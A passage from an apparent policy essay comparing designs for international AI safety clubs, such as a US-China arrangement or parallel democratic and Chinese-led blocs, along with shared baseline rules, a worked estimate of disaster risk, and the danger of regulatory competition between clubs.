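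A club built around the US and China would include the two countries that matter most. Barrett's work suggests that very small groups can hold together without penalties, and Drezner expects other states to follow when the great powers agree. But neither government can easily punish the other for cheating, and a new president or a trade dispute could end the arrangement. European and developing countries would also have to accept rules written by the two governments that would gain most from loose ones.

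In the third design, democracies would keep a strict club with shared tests and access to one another's technology. China could develop its own rules with its partners, perhaps through WAICO. Both groups would accept a short list of common requirements, such as incident reports, a method for evaluating models and a ban on publishing the weights of models that fail certain tests. The ban would be the hardest to agree on, but without it the requirements would do little about models that anyone can copy.

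A modest baseline could still be worth having. In the ten-state example, the nine careful states each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the outsider has a 10 percent chance. If a baseline cut the outsider's risk to 5 percent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would fall from about 18 percent to 13 percent. Full compliance with the club's standards would lower it to just under 10 percent. The baseline would achieve a little over half of that reduction, as long as the outsider followed it.

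Two clubs could also compete for members by offering weaker rules, as some shipping registries did to attract shipowners. A developer might move to a country in the laxer club, or a government might drop its stricter tests, arguing that the baseline was enough. The text should therefore describe the baseline as a minimum and protect each club's right to refuse models that don't meet its own standard.

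Democracies could negotiate a baseline with China before their club is finished. They could write shared tests among themselves while American and Chinese officials worked on the incident channel. Giving the two tasks to different bodies would help, because a dispute over chips would not then automatically stop the exchange of warnings. Governments already do this in nuclear energy, where the suppliers' club controls exports, a separate convention covers reactor safety, and rival states belong to both.
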